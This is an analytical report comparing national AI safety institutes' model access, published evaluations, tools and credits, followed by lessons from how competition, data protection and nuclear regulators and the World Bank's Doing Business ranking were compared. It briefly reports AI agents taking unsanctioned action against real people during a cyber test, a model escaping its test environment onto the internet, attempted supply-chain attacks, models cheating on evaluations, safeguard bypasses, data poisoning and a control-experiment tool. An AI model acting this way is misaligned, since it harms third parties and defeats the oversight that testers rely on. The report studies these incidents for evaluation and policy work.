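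On paper, the Act gives the office access to "inside information" from every developer that sells such models in the EU, including those that would never grant access voluntarily. The office may be notified of a model before its release, but the Act does not guarantee it time to test the model before it goes on sale. It is also unclear how often the office has used its right to examine a model. If it has not used that right, it may learn less than an institute that regularly examines models under voluntary agreements.

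The evidence for the other institutes is much patchier. The Centre for Future Generations reported in 2024 that Singapore had already "red-teamed" a frontier model, or attacked it to find weaknesses, but its testers could have done that with either early access or a public product. Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but that does not establish that its staff see models early.

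Australia's institute was still being set up in May 2026, when the government signed an agreement with the UK to exchange information about AI risks and good testing practice. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes cooperation between institutes rather than a developer's promise to supply a model. In South Korea, any legal demand for information would probably have to come from the science ministry, which enforces the country's AI law.

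As in the budget table, "not established" below means unconfirmed, not absent.

| Body | Highest level documented | Developers | Time before release | Law or goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Inside information | Anthropic and OpenAI; Google promises "priority" access | Not established | Goodwill |
| United States: the centre | Safeguards off | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Not established | Goodwill |
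| United States: June 2026 review | Early access | Developers of closed models that take part | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary in law |
| European Union | Inside information, as a legal right | All that sell general-purpose models in the EU | No guaranteed period | Law |
| Singapore | Not established; tested a frontier model by 2024 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
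| Japan | Not established | Memorandum with Anthropic | Not established | Goodwill |
| Australia | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| South Korea, Canada, France, India | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The time column has the most gaps and may be the easiest to fill. Developers could state in each system card how many days each outside tester had access to the model, which would reveal little of commercial value.

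### Why access differs

The table is only a partial guide to the quality of each institute's testing. Quality has some influence on access, and developers told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they had chosen the UK institute for its work. But the events of September 2026 are strong evidence that other factors matter at least as much, because the quality of the institute's testing did not fall that month and recover in October.

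The most obvious factor is the developers' home country. Most companies that have published agreements with institutes are American, and the US government can put pressure on them in ways that the British and Japanese governments cannot. France and Canada have their own developers, Mistral and Cohere, so their institutes could perhaps get better access to those companies' models than to American ones. A comparison limited to the largest American developers would miss this.

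Security clearance matters more as testing becomes more secret. An institute whose staff lack suitable clearances may be excluded from classified tests, however good its scientists are. This could be a particular problem for a university-based institute like Singapore's, although a government could clear a small team there.

An institute also needs enough people to use its access. A few weeks with an unreleased model are of little use unless testers have their tasks and software ready before it arrives. The UK institute's technical staff include specialists in attacking safeguards. The US centre has agreements with more developers but far fewer staff, so it may be able to do less with each model.

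Diplomatic weight is harder to measure. The reported reversal came about two and a half weeks after the request became public. Reuters gave no reason for it, but the UK is a close American ally and runs the best-known institute outside the US. A smaller country might have waited much longer, or might never have been given access in the first place.

A low level of access may also reflect an institute's mandate. Japan's institute can write guidance on how to evaluate models without testing each one before release, and Canada's can fund university research that uses public models. Early access matters most to an institute whose government has told it to find dangerous abilities in time for the developer to respond. Australia's ministers asked their institute to do this, so its empty cells in the table are more serious.

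### Working without early access

Institutes without agreements of their own can learn from those that have them. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* records a 2024 agreement between the American and British governments to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff. The UK institute also passes on good practice through the network and through agreements with individual countries, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*.

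Partners mostly learn how to test models. A new institute can adopt tasks and scoring methods that took another institute years to develop, and its staff can check their results against a more experienced team's. Partnership does not in itself give them access to unreleased models. Developers usually share these in confidence, and the June order provides for nondisclosure rules, so a partner may not learn the results until the model is public.

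Joint testing is easiest with open-weight models, because no member needs a developer's permission. For its first joint exercise, in 2024, the network used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released that month. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks.

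Any institute can get the weights of an open-weight model, which is the top level of access on the scale. Its staff can then remove the safeguards, retrain the model and repeat a test years later on the same version. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a team in Seoul or Ottawa could use them as a fairly good substitute in that field.

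The main drawback of open-weight models is that, unless a developer volunteers one early, every institute starts work on it on the same day as potential attackers. Developers cannot recall published weights, so testers who find a serious danger can warn people but cannot get the release delayed. The American review does not help, because it covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

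An institute that downloads a large model also has to supply the computing power and keep the tests contained. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from an outside group's test environment in August and reached the open internet. An institute that lacks the staff to prevent this would be safer testing the model on a more experienced partner's machines.

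## Counting and weighing what the institutes produce

Access to a model matters only if testers learn something from it and someone uses what they learn. How well a count of publications measures this depends heavily on what is counted. A count of blog posts, for example, would give an announcement the same weight as a report on model tests. The blog of the UK's AI Security Institute had 33 posts from 2025 and another 41 from 2026 by 26 October. Only five of those 41 are mainly about tests of models named in the title or summary. Four announce agreements, with Germany, Australia, Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs, and at least two concern an incident in the institute's own testing.

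### How to build an output list

Calendar years are simplest to use because the institutes' financial years start in different months. An output counts toward the year in which the institute first published it, and a revision counts as new only if it adds results. NIST updated the joint assessment of Kimi K3 about three weeks after publishing it, but the two versions count as one output. Japan's institute published its guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems in September 2024 and has revised them since. A list for 2025 and 2026 would omit them unless someone checked the revisions for new results.

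Nearly everything the institutes produce falls into six categories. Evaluations report how particular models performed. Tools are software or test tasks that other people can run. Guidance sets out what developers or testers should do, papers report research on a risk or a method, and grants fund other people's research. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests, usually to improve their methods. An output that fits two categories, such as a paper that comes with software, should count once, under whichever part people are more likely to use.

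Whole counting gives every participant in a shared piece of work one full credit, so adding up the institutes' totals counts the same work more than once. Fractional counting avoids this double counting by dividing one credit among the participants, but an equal split is usually a guess at how much each contributed. Whole counting is the better choice if the list marks shared items and keeps a separate total that counts each item once.

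The list also needs to show whether the institute made each output, helped to make it, paid for it or only announced it. The table applies these rules to eight items.

| Item | First published | Category | Whose work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy cyber range report | December 2026 | Evaluation | UK institute; SpecterOps helped to build the range |
| Kimi K3 assessment | July 2026 | Evaluation | UK institute and US centre |
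| DualChem | October 2026 | Tool | Scale AI, with the US centre |
| Inspect | Spring 2024 | Tool | UK institute, with many outside contributors |
| Inspect Evals | November 2024 | Tool | UK institute and others at first; now Generality Labs |
| First 60 Alignment Project awards | February 2026 | Grants | UK institute and partners paid; the research is the grantees' |
| Joint test of AI agents | July 2025 | Joint exercise | The network |
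| UK–Germany statement | June 2026 | None | Announcement |

Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations, is the hardest output to attribute. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it, according to the group's *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, but it began with contributions from the UK institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The UK institute therefore deserves credit for helping to start the collection, but not for every one of the 200 or more evaluations it now contains. The Vector Institute is a Toronto research body separate from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so none of the collection counts toward Canada's total.

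### What the UK institute has published

#### The Zero Energy cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The institute's earlier range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company and contains a route that its designers planted. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results from a network with stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

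When testers plant a route through the range, they know the range can be solved, and they can score how far a model gets. Without a planted route, a failure may only mean that there was no way in, but a success is more impressive because the model found a weakness that nobody planted.

The institute tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
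| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve independent runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 74% or more, so the result isn't a fluke. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons not to apply it directly to real companies. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out any runs that did not finish.

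The models succeeded sooner than the institute had expected. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". On this range, the institute has only time and cost left to measure for these two models, but it plans to test other companies' models too. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, far less than five months of expert work. Staffing probably limits this kind of output more than an institute's budget for running models does.

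AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appears twice on the institute's website, as a blog post and as a technical report, but counts as one output.

#### Other evaluations and the Trends Report

In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of the institute's simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to solve one from start to finish. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

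The AI Security Institute also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats takes a shortcut instead of doing the task, so a high score means little until someone has checked how the model earned it. The US centre has published research on the same problem.

The first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, drew on two years of the institute's evaluations. It found that testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. A simple count of publications undervalues a report like this because it counts two years of testing the same as a single post. Adding up the report and all the evaluations behind it overvalues the work because it counts some results twice.

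#### Tools, research and grants

Inspect, the institute's best-known tool, dates from 2024 and lets researchers build tests with several steps, score models on them and keep detailed logs. In August 2025 the institute added a toolkit for running AI agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from real systems. ControlArena, for experiments on keeping AI systems under control, followed in October. In 2026 the institute released optstop, which saves computing by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. Its Engineering Playbook, from June 2026, explains how to build the rest of an evaluation system, including containment, cost control and computing. A new institute might find the Playbook more useful than any single test result.

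The research covers much more than cyber-attacks. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published the institute's study of how chatbots persuade people. Another study, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, suggested that attackers could corrupt a model's training data more easily than researchers had thought. In October 2026 the institute reported on protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training could undo it.

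In April 2025, the institute announced 20 grants for protecting society from AI risks. The Alignment Project's first 60 awards came in February 2026. A coalition of funders provided the money, so the institute should not get full credit for the awards. Papers by grantees belong in a separate list of work the institute paid for.

#### An incident that produced several posts

During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report, then an account of security changes to its evaluations, then an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. In a simple count, this one containment failure adds three outputs to the institute's total. The institute was right to publish, and one that hid such an incident would look better than it deserved. But the three posts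 should be grouped as one event and marked as a failure.

### What the US centre has published

The US centre's list is shorter, and most of the evaluations it has made public are of Chinese models. In its March presentation, NIST (2026) described four kinds of testing: general capabilities, national security risks, the security of AI agents, and "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

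| Model | Date | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | Published September 2025 | Security weaknesses; repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Tested November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Published May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | Published July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
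| Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Published July 2026 | Well behind the best US models on cyber tasks |

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why governments wanted their own tests. *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (Doolpa, 2026), a secondary source, reports that the model solved 44% of a private set of software tasks, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, but that the two tied on one mathematics test. The centre also found that the model did better on the evaluations DeepSeek had published than on the centre's own. Doolpa attributes this to DeepSeek picking favourable tests. That may be right, but the model could also have seen similar questions in training.

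CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report, rates the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it rates the model as similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from about four months earlier. The UK institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks from its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This overlap is useful because similar results from separate tests of the same model make each result more credible. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro does not contradict the British range, because it covers general abilities, not just cyber.

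The centre uses a method inspired by item response theory to compare models that have taken different tests. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 200-point lead means about three times.

NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models. That finding has limited practical value because users can remove the model's safeguards.

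The centre's guidance may reach more people than its evaluations. In January 2025, under its original name, it published a second draft of guidelines on the misuse of AI models. A later document, NIST AI 800-3, recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their results. NIST AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to describe current practices and problems in monitoring AI systems after deployment. In November 2026 the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift.

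NIST also lists an initiative on standards for AI agents, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined and an agreement to help with government purchasing. These are announcements until they produce a standard, a paper or an evaluation.

### The other institutes and the network

Much less information is public about the remaining institutes, partly because their work is spread across other organisations. Japan's institute mostly produces guides, but its staff also publish research, such as the comparison of policy documents by Semitsu and colleagues. Anyone who credits Singapore's institute with the AI Verify Foundation's software should also count the foundation's staff and money.

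Papers by Canada's CIFAR grantees count as work the institute funded. The four French bodies in INESIA publish under their own names, and some of their work would exist without INESIA. A search for South Korea's output would start with the research institute that hosts its AI Safety Institute. An English-language search of the institutes' own websites would miss much of this work.

Australia's institute is too new for a count to mean much. Its May 2026 agreement with the UK institute is an announcement. A fair comparison would look at what each institute produced in its first year. By May 2024, six months after its launch, the UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers, a public testing framework and results from tests of several leading models. Unlike Australia's institute, it had also inherited a taskforce.

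The network's work belongs in its own row, not in each member's total. In July 2025 the members published a joint exercise on AI agents, covering fraud, cyber-attacks and leaks of sensitive information. Its aim was to improve how institutes test agents, so its results are mostly lessons about method, not a verdict on the models' safety. The members published agreed practices and open questions for evaluations in February 2026, and met in Seoul that July to continue that work.

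A member can contribute to such an exercise by designing tests, running them, checking translations or lending its name. Credit should go to the institutes that a report names for particular tasks. If the report names only the network, a list can record at most that each member took part.

### When the US centre had to stop publishing

In June 2026, officials ordered the US centre to pause its public reports on models, but not its testing. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal story.

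Between September 2025 and May 2026, the centre published evaluations of Chinese models about once every three months. Oddly, it then published two within a week in July, weeks after officials had told it to stop. After that the reports seem to have stopped. When the centre took its new name in the autumn, the news section of NIST's page about it still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment from July.

A monthly chart would therefore show the centre's output rising just after the order. Both July reports were about Chinese open-weight models, which the centre could examine without a developer's confidential information. Officials may have made an exception for them, but have given no public explanation.

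In November, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That seems accurate for reports on individual models since July, but it was too broad as a description of all the centre's research. Scale AI had released DualChem with the centre in October, and the draft guidance on uplift came out two weeks after the story.

Politicians from both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked for the specific reason for blocking the reports and set a deadline of 1 September. The letter, from the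 Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. Budd wrote almost seven weeks before Khanna, although ABC News dated Congress's questions to August.

Even before the pause, the number of published reports was a poor guide to the centre's output. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published only about five reports on particular models, including two with the UK institute in 2024. One report can cover several evaluations, so the share that was published is uncertain, but most of the work was clearly unpublished.

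An output list can separate published work from unpublished work that other evidence shows took place. Calculations of output per year should also exclude months under a publication ban. The public still loses information when reports go unpublished. For example, a company choosing between models gets no help from an evaluation it can't read.

### One assessment on two websites

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is on NIST's website and also listed on the UK institute's blog, so adding up the two institutes' evaluations will count it twice. Counts based on the news section of the US centre's main page will miss it, as will counts that exclude joint work.

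Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, a week after the release and before most people could download the model. A count of outputs does not reflect that timing, which may have been one of the most useful things about the assessment.

One of the institutes' two tests was ExploitBench, a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each weakness into a working attack. It earns credit for milestones along the way, the last of which is being able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the last milestone. The strongest models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

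The other test was The Last Ones, the UK institute's range with a planted route of 32 steps across about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two most reliable |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |

One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. That one success shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once it has a way in. No model had completed this range before April, so an open-weight model had caught up on this test in about three months. The institutes called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench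 alone, so that estimate was less precise than those for other models.

The British institute supplied the range, a university supplied the other test, and the charts are credited to the US centre. Both institutes therefore contributed, but these details don't show how they divided the work. The shared evaluation should count once in each institute's row and only once in the combined total. The UK institute also planned to run its standard cyber tasks on Kimi K3 after the weights were released. If it published those results, they would count as a separate British output.

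### Credits in developers' documents

The OpenAI and Anthropic system cards that credit the UK institute with finding vulnerabilities list none found by the US centre, according to Transformer. These credits are better evidence than an institute's own publicity because the developers chose to give them.

The zero for the US centre is much harder to interpret. The centre may have found nothing, may not have tested those safeguards, or may have found flaws that the cards do not credit to it. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. A tally based only on the 2026 documents would leave out this evidence that the centre can do such work.

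The number of flaws is also a weak measure. One tester may report a single broad weakness that another would split into five, and a trivial flaw counts as much as one that lets a user get instructions for making a weapon. If two models share a safeguard, the same flaw can appear in documents from different developers or in successive documents from one developer. Anyone repeating Transformer's comparison should therefore list each flaw with the model, its severity, who found it and whether the developer fixed it.

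Even a careful list of credits would partly reflect access and staff numbers, and the UK institute has far more staff. Dividing the credits by the number of testers would be fairer, but with two documents and no credits for one institute, the result would still be too uncertain to rank the institutes.

### Signs that someone used the work

Outputs matter more when they change what other people do. The best public evidence of this is for Inspect, which had more than 50 contributors in November 2024, by the AI Security Institute's count, and more than 240 by June 2026. Code contributors are only a small part of a tool's users, but their contributions show that outsiders cared enough to improve the software.

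Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deception, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. AISI quoted Apollo as saying that Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also praises the developers for often answering complex questions within minutes or hours. METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect.

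The US centre also appears to use some of this British-founded work. The maintainers of Inspect Evals list the centre among their users on Manifund, a website for funding projects. They have an interest in naming prominent users, so confirmation from the centre would be better evidence. If they are right, some American evaluations depend partly on a tool that the UK institute helped to start, and ranking the two institutes by their totals makes even less sense.

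Evaluations can also prompt other public bodies to act. When the UK institute published its Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, as Constantin reported. The centre had reviewed the range's design, so it was not independent, but it was the agency best placed to turn the result into advice.

Legislators have also used the US centre's findings to support their arguments. Budd's letter cited its DeepSeek evaluations, and Khanna's quoted the joint assessment of Kimi K3, though neither letter changed the law.

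| Sign of use | Example | How public is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer fixes a flaw | OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT Agent | Only if the developer or institute reports it |
| Others adopt a tool | Apollo Research and METR use Inspect | Often public, especially for open-source software |
| Another agency acts | The National Cyber Security Centre's advice | Public advice is visible; classified advice is not |
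| Legislators cite a finding | Budd's and Khanna's letters | Usually public |
| A law relies on an output | Not established | Public, once the law is published |

A citation in law would be the easiest of these to verify, but it is evidence that an institute's work is used only if the law relies on something the institute produced, such as a testing method or a technical standard. A law that names an institute, as South Korea's does, is evidence of the institute's mandate.

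Fixed flaws are probably the most valuable sign of an institute's work and the hardest to count. Developers have good reasons to keep a flaw secret before they fix it, but few afterwards. They could then publish how many flaws each institute reported, how many they fixed and how long that took, without explaining how to exploit any of them.

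## How comparisons of other public bodies have worked

Competition authorities, data protection authorities and nuclear regulators each do different jobs in different countries under the same name, as AI safety institutes do. People have nonetheless compared all three across borders for years. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking compared countries' business rules, not public bodies, but of these four cases it had the clearest effect on governments and the worst ending.

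### Competition authorities

Competition authorities investigate cartels and review mergers. In 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting figures from them on their resources and enforcement, because the public data were scattered and inconsistent. Its database, CompStats, has grown to cover 73 jurisdictions.

Half of the authorities enforce only competition law. The rest have at least one other job, most often consumer protection, so the OECD asks each authority how many of its staff work on competition. The OECD's *Resources and institutional setting* puts the average share between 45% and 48%. Comparing total staff would therefore roughly double the apparent size of a typical competition team, and the error would be largest for the authorities with the most other duties. A rough split is much better than none, although the OECD acknowledges that it is hard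 to make for people who support several kinds of work.

Between 2015–17 and 2022–24, the average number of competition staff rose from 123 to 145. Staff numbers rose in 46 jurisdictions, fell in 17 and stayed the same in two. (These add up to 65, although the OECD gives the sample as 63.) Budgets rose too, but inflation accounted for a large part of the increase. The OECD found that the average budget grew by 10.7% in cash terms and 4.7% in real terms in 2023.

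The OECD publishes averages by region and for members and non-members, but does not rank individual authorities. This makes the figures hard to misuse against any one authority, but a regional average does little to help a legislator judge whether the national authority is too small. There is also no good evidence that CompStats changed any authority's budget. The OECD attributes the growth to new responsibilities, more complex cases and young authorities still building up their staff.

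Global Competition Review, a trade publication, rates individual competition authorities with up to five stars. In 2022 it gave three stars to the Competition Council of Latvia and to the Belgian and Swiss authorities, although Latvia's had the smallest budget of the three, so a larger budget does not guarantee a higher rating. The Latvian council noted in 2021 that the reviewers survey outside competition lawyers, which means the ratings depend partly on reputation.

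More than 140 countries have such an authority, but the rating covered 36 authorities that year, 32 in 2022 and 29 in 2024. An authority that claims to be "among the world's leading" bodies may just be one of those the reviewers looked at.

Official evaluators have used the star ratings anyway. Britain's National Audit Office cited them in a 2010 report on the country's competition bodies, according to FTI Consulting's *UK Competition Enforcement, Public and Private*. In 2024 the British authority got five stars and praise for being "feared". A similar survey of AI developers would be much riskier. Companies cannot opt out of competition law, but most AI safety institutes need developers' goodwill to see a model early, so developers might give the best ratings to the institutes that gave them the least trouble.

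### Data protection authorities

Every country in the European Economic Area has at least one authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. These authorities all apply the same law, which should make them easier to compare than competition authorities. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where they meet, has surveyed their budgets and staff several times.

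The European Data Protection Board's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022) deals with differing mandates mainly through footnotes. The Danish budget also covers video surveillance, credit information and debt recovery, and the Estonian budget also covers freedom of information. The board told readers to allow for such differences but did not ask how much of each budget went on the GDPR, so a careful reader can see that the figures are not directly comparable but cannot correct them.

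The survey also shows how easily a common questionnaire can produce misleading figures. Denmark's figure for 2020 changed between two editions because the first reported the money spent and the second reported the money granted. The staff figures are for approved posts, not people employed. Italian law provided for 200 posts, for example, but the authority had 139 staff.

Most authorities told the EDPB that they needed more money and people, as one would expect public bodies to say. The Lithuanian case is more persuasive. In 2021 government auditors assessed the main authority's own needs and concluded that it needed 32 more posts. Their estimate seems to have had some influence, though the authority got only 14.

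#### What campaigners made of the figures

Campaigners first used the comparisons to argue for more funding. In 2020 the browser company Brave reported that only six national data protection authorities had more than ten specialist technology investigators, and blamed governments for underfunding the authorities, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. Johnny Ryan was then Brave's chief policy officer. In *5 years* (2023), which he wrote for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, Ryan concluded that lack of funding did not appear to be the main problem.

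By then the authorities had much more money. The ICCL put their combined budget at €167.1 million in 2016 and €337.6 million in 2022. The same report elsewhere gives €326.7 million for 2022, and its figure for Germany's share, 32%, matches only the lower total. Growth peaked at 20% in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, then fell to 2% in 2021 and recovered to 12% in 2022. The new law is the obvious cause of the peak. The campaigners' reports may have contributed to the recovery, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

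The ICCL's main target was Ireland, which is responsible for Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft because their European headquarters are there. IEU Monitoring (2021) reported that an earlier ICCL report found Spain's authority had sent its counterparts ten times as many draft decisions as Ireland's, on a significantly smaller budget. Authorities with the same legal mandate can have very different caseloads, and this comparison is unfair to Ireland if cases against the largest technology companies take more work, which seems likely.

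The ICCL had better evidence in the votes of other authorities, which can overrule a draft decision they consider too weak. It first reported that they had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU cases, then changed the figure to 67% after the EDPB reclassified one decision. Those percentages are consistent with a change from six of eight decisions to six of nine. They exclude settlements, which Ireland used to close 83% of the cross-border complaints it received. The criticism may still be right, since no other country was overruled nearly as often, but percentages based on so few decisions are much less precise than they look.

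noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) shows how much depends on the choice of measure. noyb, a privacy group that brings cases against companies, divided the number of fines by the number of cases from 2018 to 2023. Slovakia came first with 6.84% and the Netherlands last with 0.03%. Ireland was near the bottom with 0.26%, but first by the value of its fines, which averaged about €476 million a year. An authority that makes it easy to complain will also tend to do badly on noyb's measure, because every minor complaint adds to the number of cases.

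noyb also found that the Dutch budget had risen by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects more money to produce more of a particular output. It is weaker evidence that the Dutch authority wasted the money, because the authority also gives advice and handles reports of data breaches. noyb went on to set the authority's €37 million budget against its €1.98 million in fines and called the difference a hole in the state budget, as if the purpose of a regulator were to pay for itself.

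### Nuclear regulators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of senior regulators to review nuclear regulators in other countries, but it does not rank them. These reviews are called Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions. The programme began in 2006, and the agency expected to have completed 150 missions by the end of 2024, according to its *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*. EU countries must host a mission every ten years.

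A mission has four steps. The host country first assesses itself using a standard questionnaire. The visiting team then interviews officials and compares what it finds with the IAEA's safety standards. It writes a report with recommendations and less pressing suggestions. A few years later, a smaller team returns to check what the country has done about them.

The reviewers examine a country's whole system for nuclear and radiation safety, so it matters much less which body has which job. In 2019 a mission made 24 recommendations to the UK, only seven of which concerned the main regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), directly or indirectly, according to ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024). A review of ONR alone would therefore have missed most of the problems. The follow-up team interviewed 13 regulatory authorities, Nuclear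 Engineering International reported.

Of the four cases, this one has the best evidence that comparison improved how public bodies work. Canada had dealt with most of its four recommendations and 16 suggestions by the time of its follow-up, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The team that returned to Britain found progress but continuing trouble with recruitment, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, but listing the faults and setting a date for the next visit make it harder for a government to forget them.

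Peer reviewers may go easy on each other, because the regulator they examine this year may examine them later. The acting head of Canada's regulator led the British follow-up and praised the UK's "continuous improvements", and Canada had hosted a mission in 2019. Agreed written standards cannot remove this problem, but they limit it by letting others show when a reviewer has overlooked a clear breach.

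The number of recommendations is also an unreliable guide to how well a country regulates. Britain received 24 and Canada four, but the countries have different numbers of regulators, and one team may combine faults that another lists separately.

Missions also take a lot of work. The IAEA has cut the number of self-assessment questions by 75%, and participants at its workshop wanted missions to cover fewer topics in countries that had already hosted two full ones. An AI safety institute with 30 staff would need a much less demanding process than the nuclear one.

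### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank published its first Doing Business report in 2004, with five indicators for 133 countries. The report eventually had 12 indicators, ten of which the Bank used to rank 190 countries, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. To make countries comparable, the Bank asked local experts what the law would require of an imaginary small or medium-sized firm, including how many days it would take to register.

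In *Doing Business*, an external review for the Bank, Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) objected that many firms do not follow the written rules. The method therefore compared laws more than firms' experience of doing business. It also relied on few experts, often just one or two per topic in a country.

#### How governments responded

The ranking got governments' attention. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said that the country should be in the top ten by 2010. India set up an effort across several ministries to move up. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that governments chose reforms strategically to improve their rank. In an experiment, the ranking also changed how professional investors judged investment opportunities, so governments had some reason to care about it.

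It is less clear that the reforms did much good. The Bank cited published research to support nine of the 11 indicators in its 2020 report, but most of those papers showed only that countries with better scores also had better results at one point in time. Alfaro and colleagues noted that just one tested whether a change in a country's score was accompanied by better results.

Some governments raised their rank by making small technical changes. Others rejected sound advice from the Bank's experts because following it would have lowered their score. Bank staff also told the reviewers they believed that officials in several countries had instructed the local experts how to answer.

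#### How the Bank's staff changed the data

The worst interference came from inside the Bank. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the Bank had hired, reconstructs what happened. In October 2017 the draft of *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but countries with similar scores had improved more. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was in sensitive negotiations to raise capital from its member countries.

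The lawyers concluded that first aides to the Bank's president and then its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the Doing Business team for a better result for China. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The team looked for data points where a change would seem defensible and altered three of them. China's score rose by nearly one point, which lifted it seven places, back to 78th.

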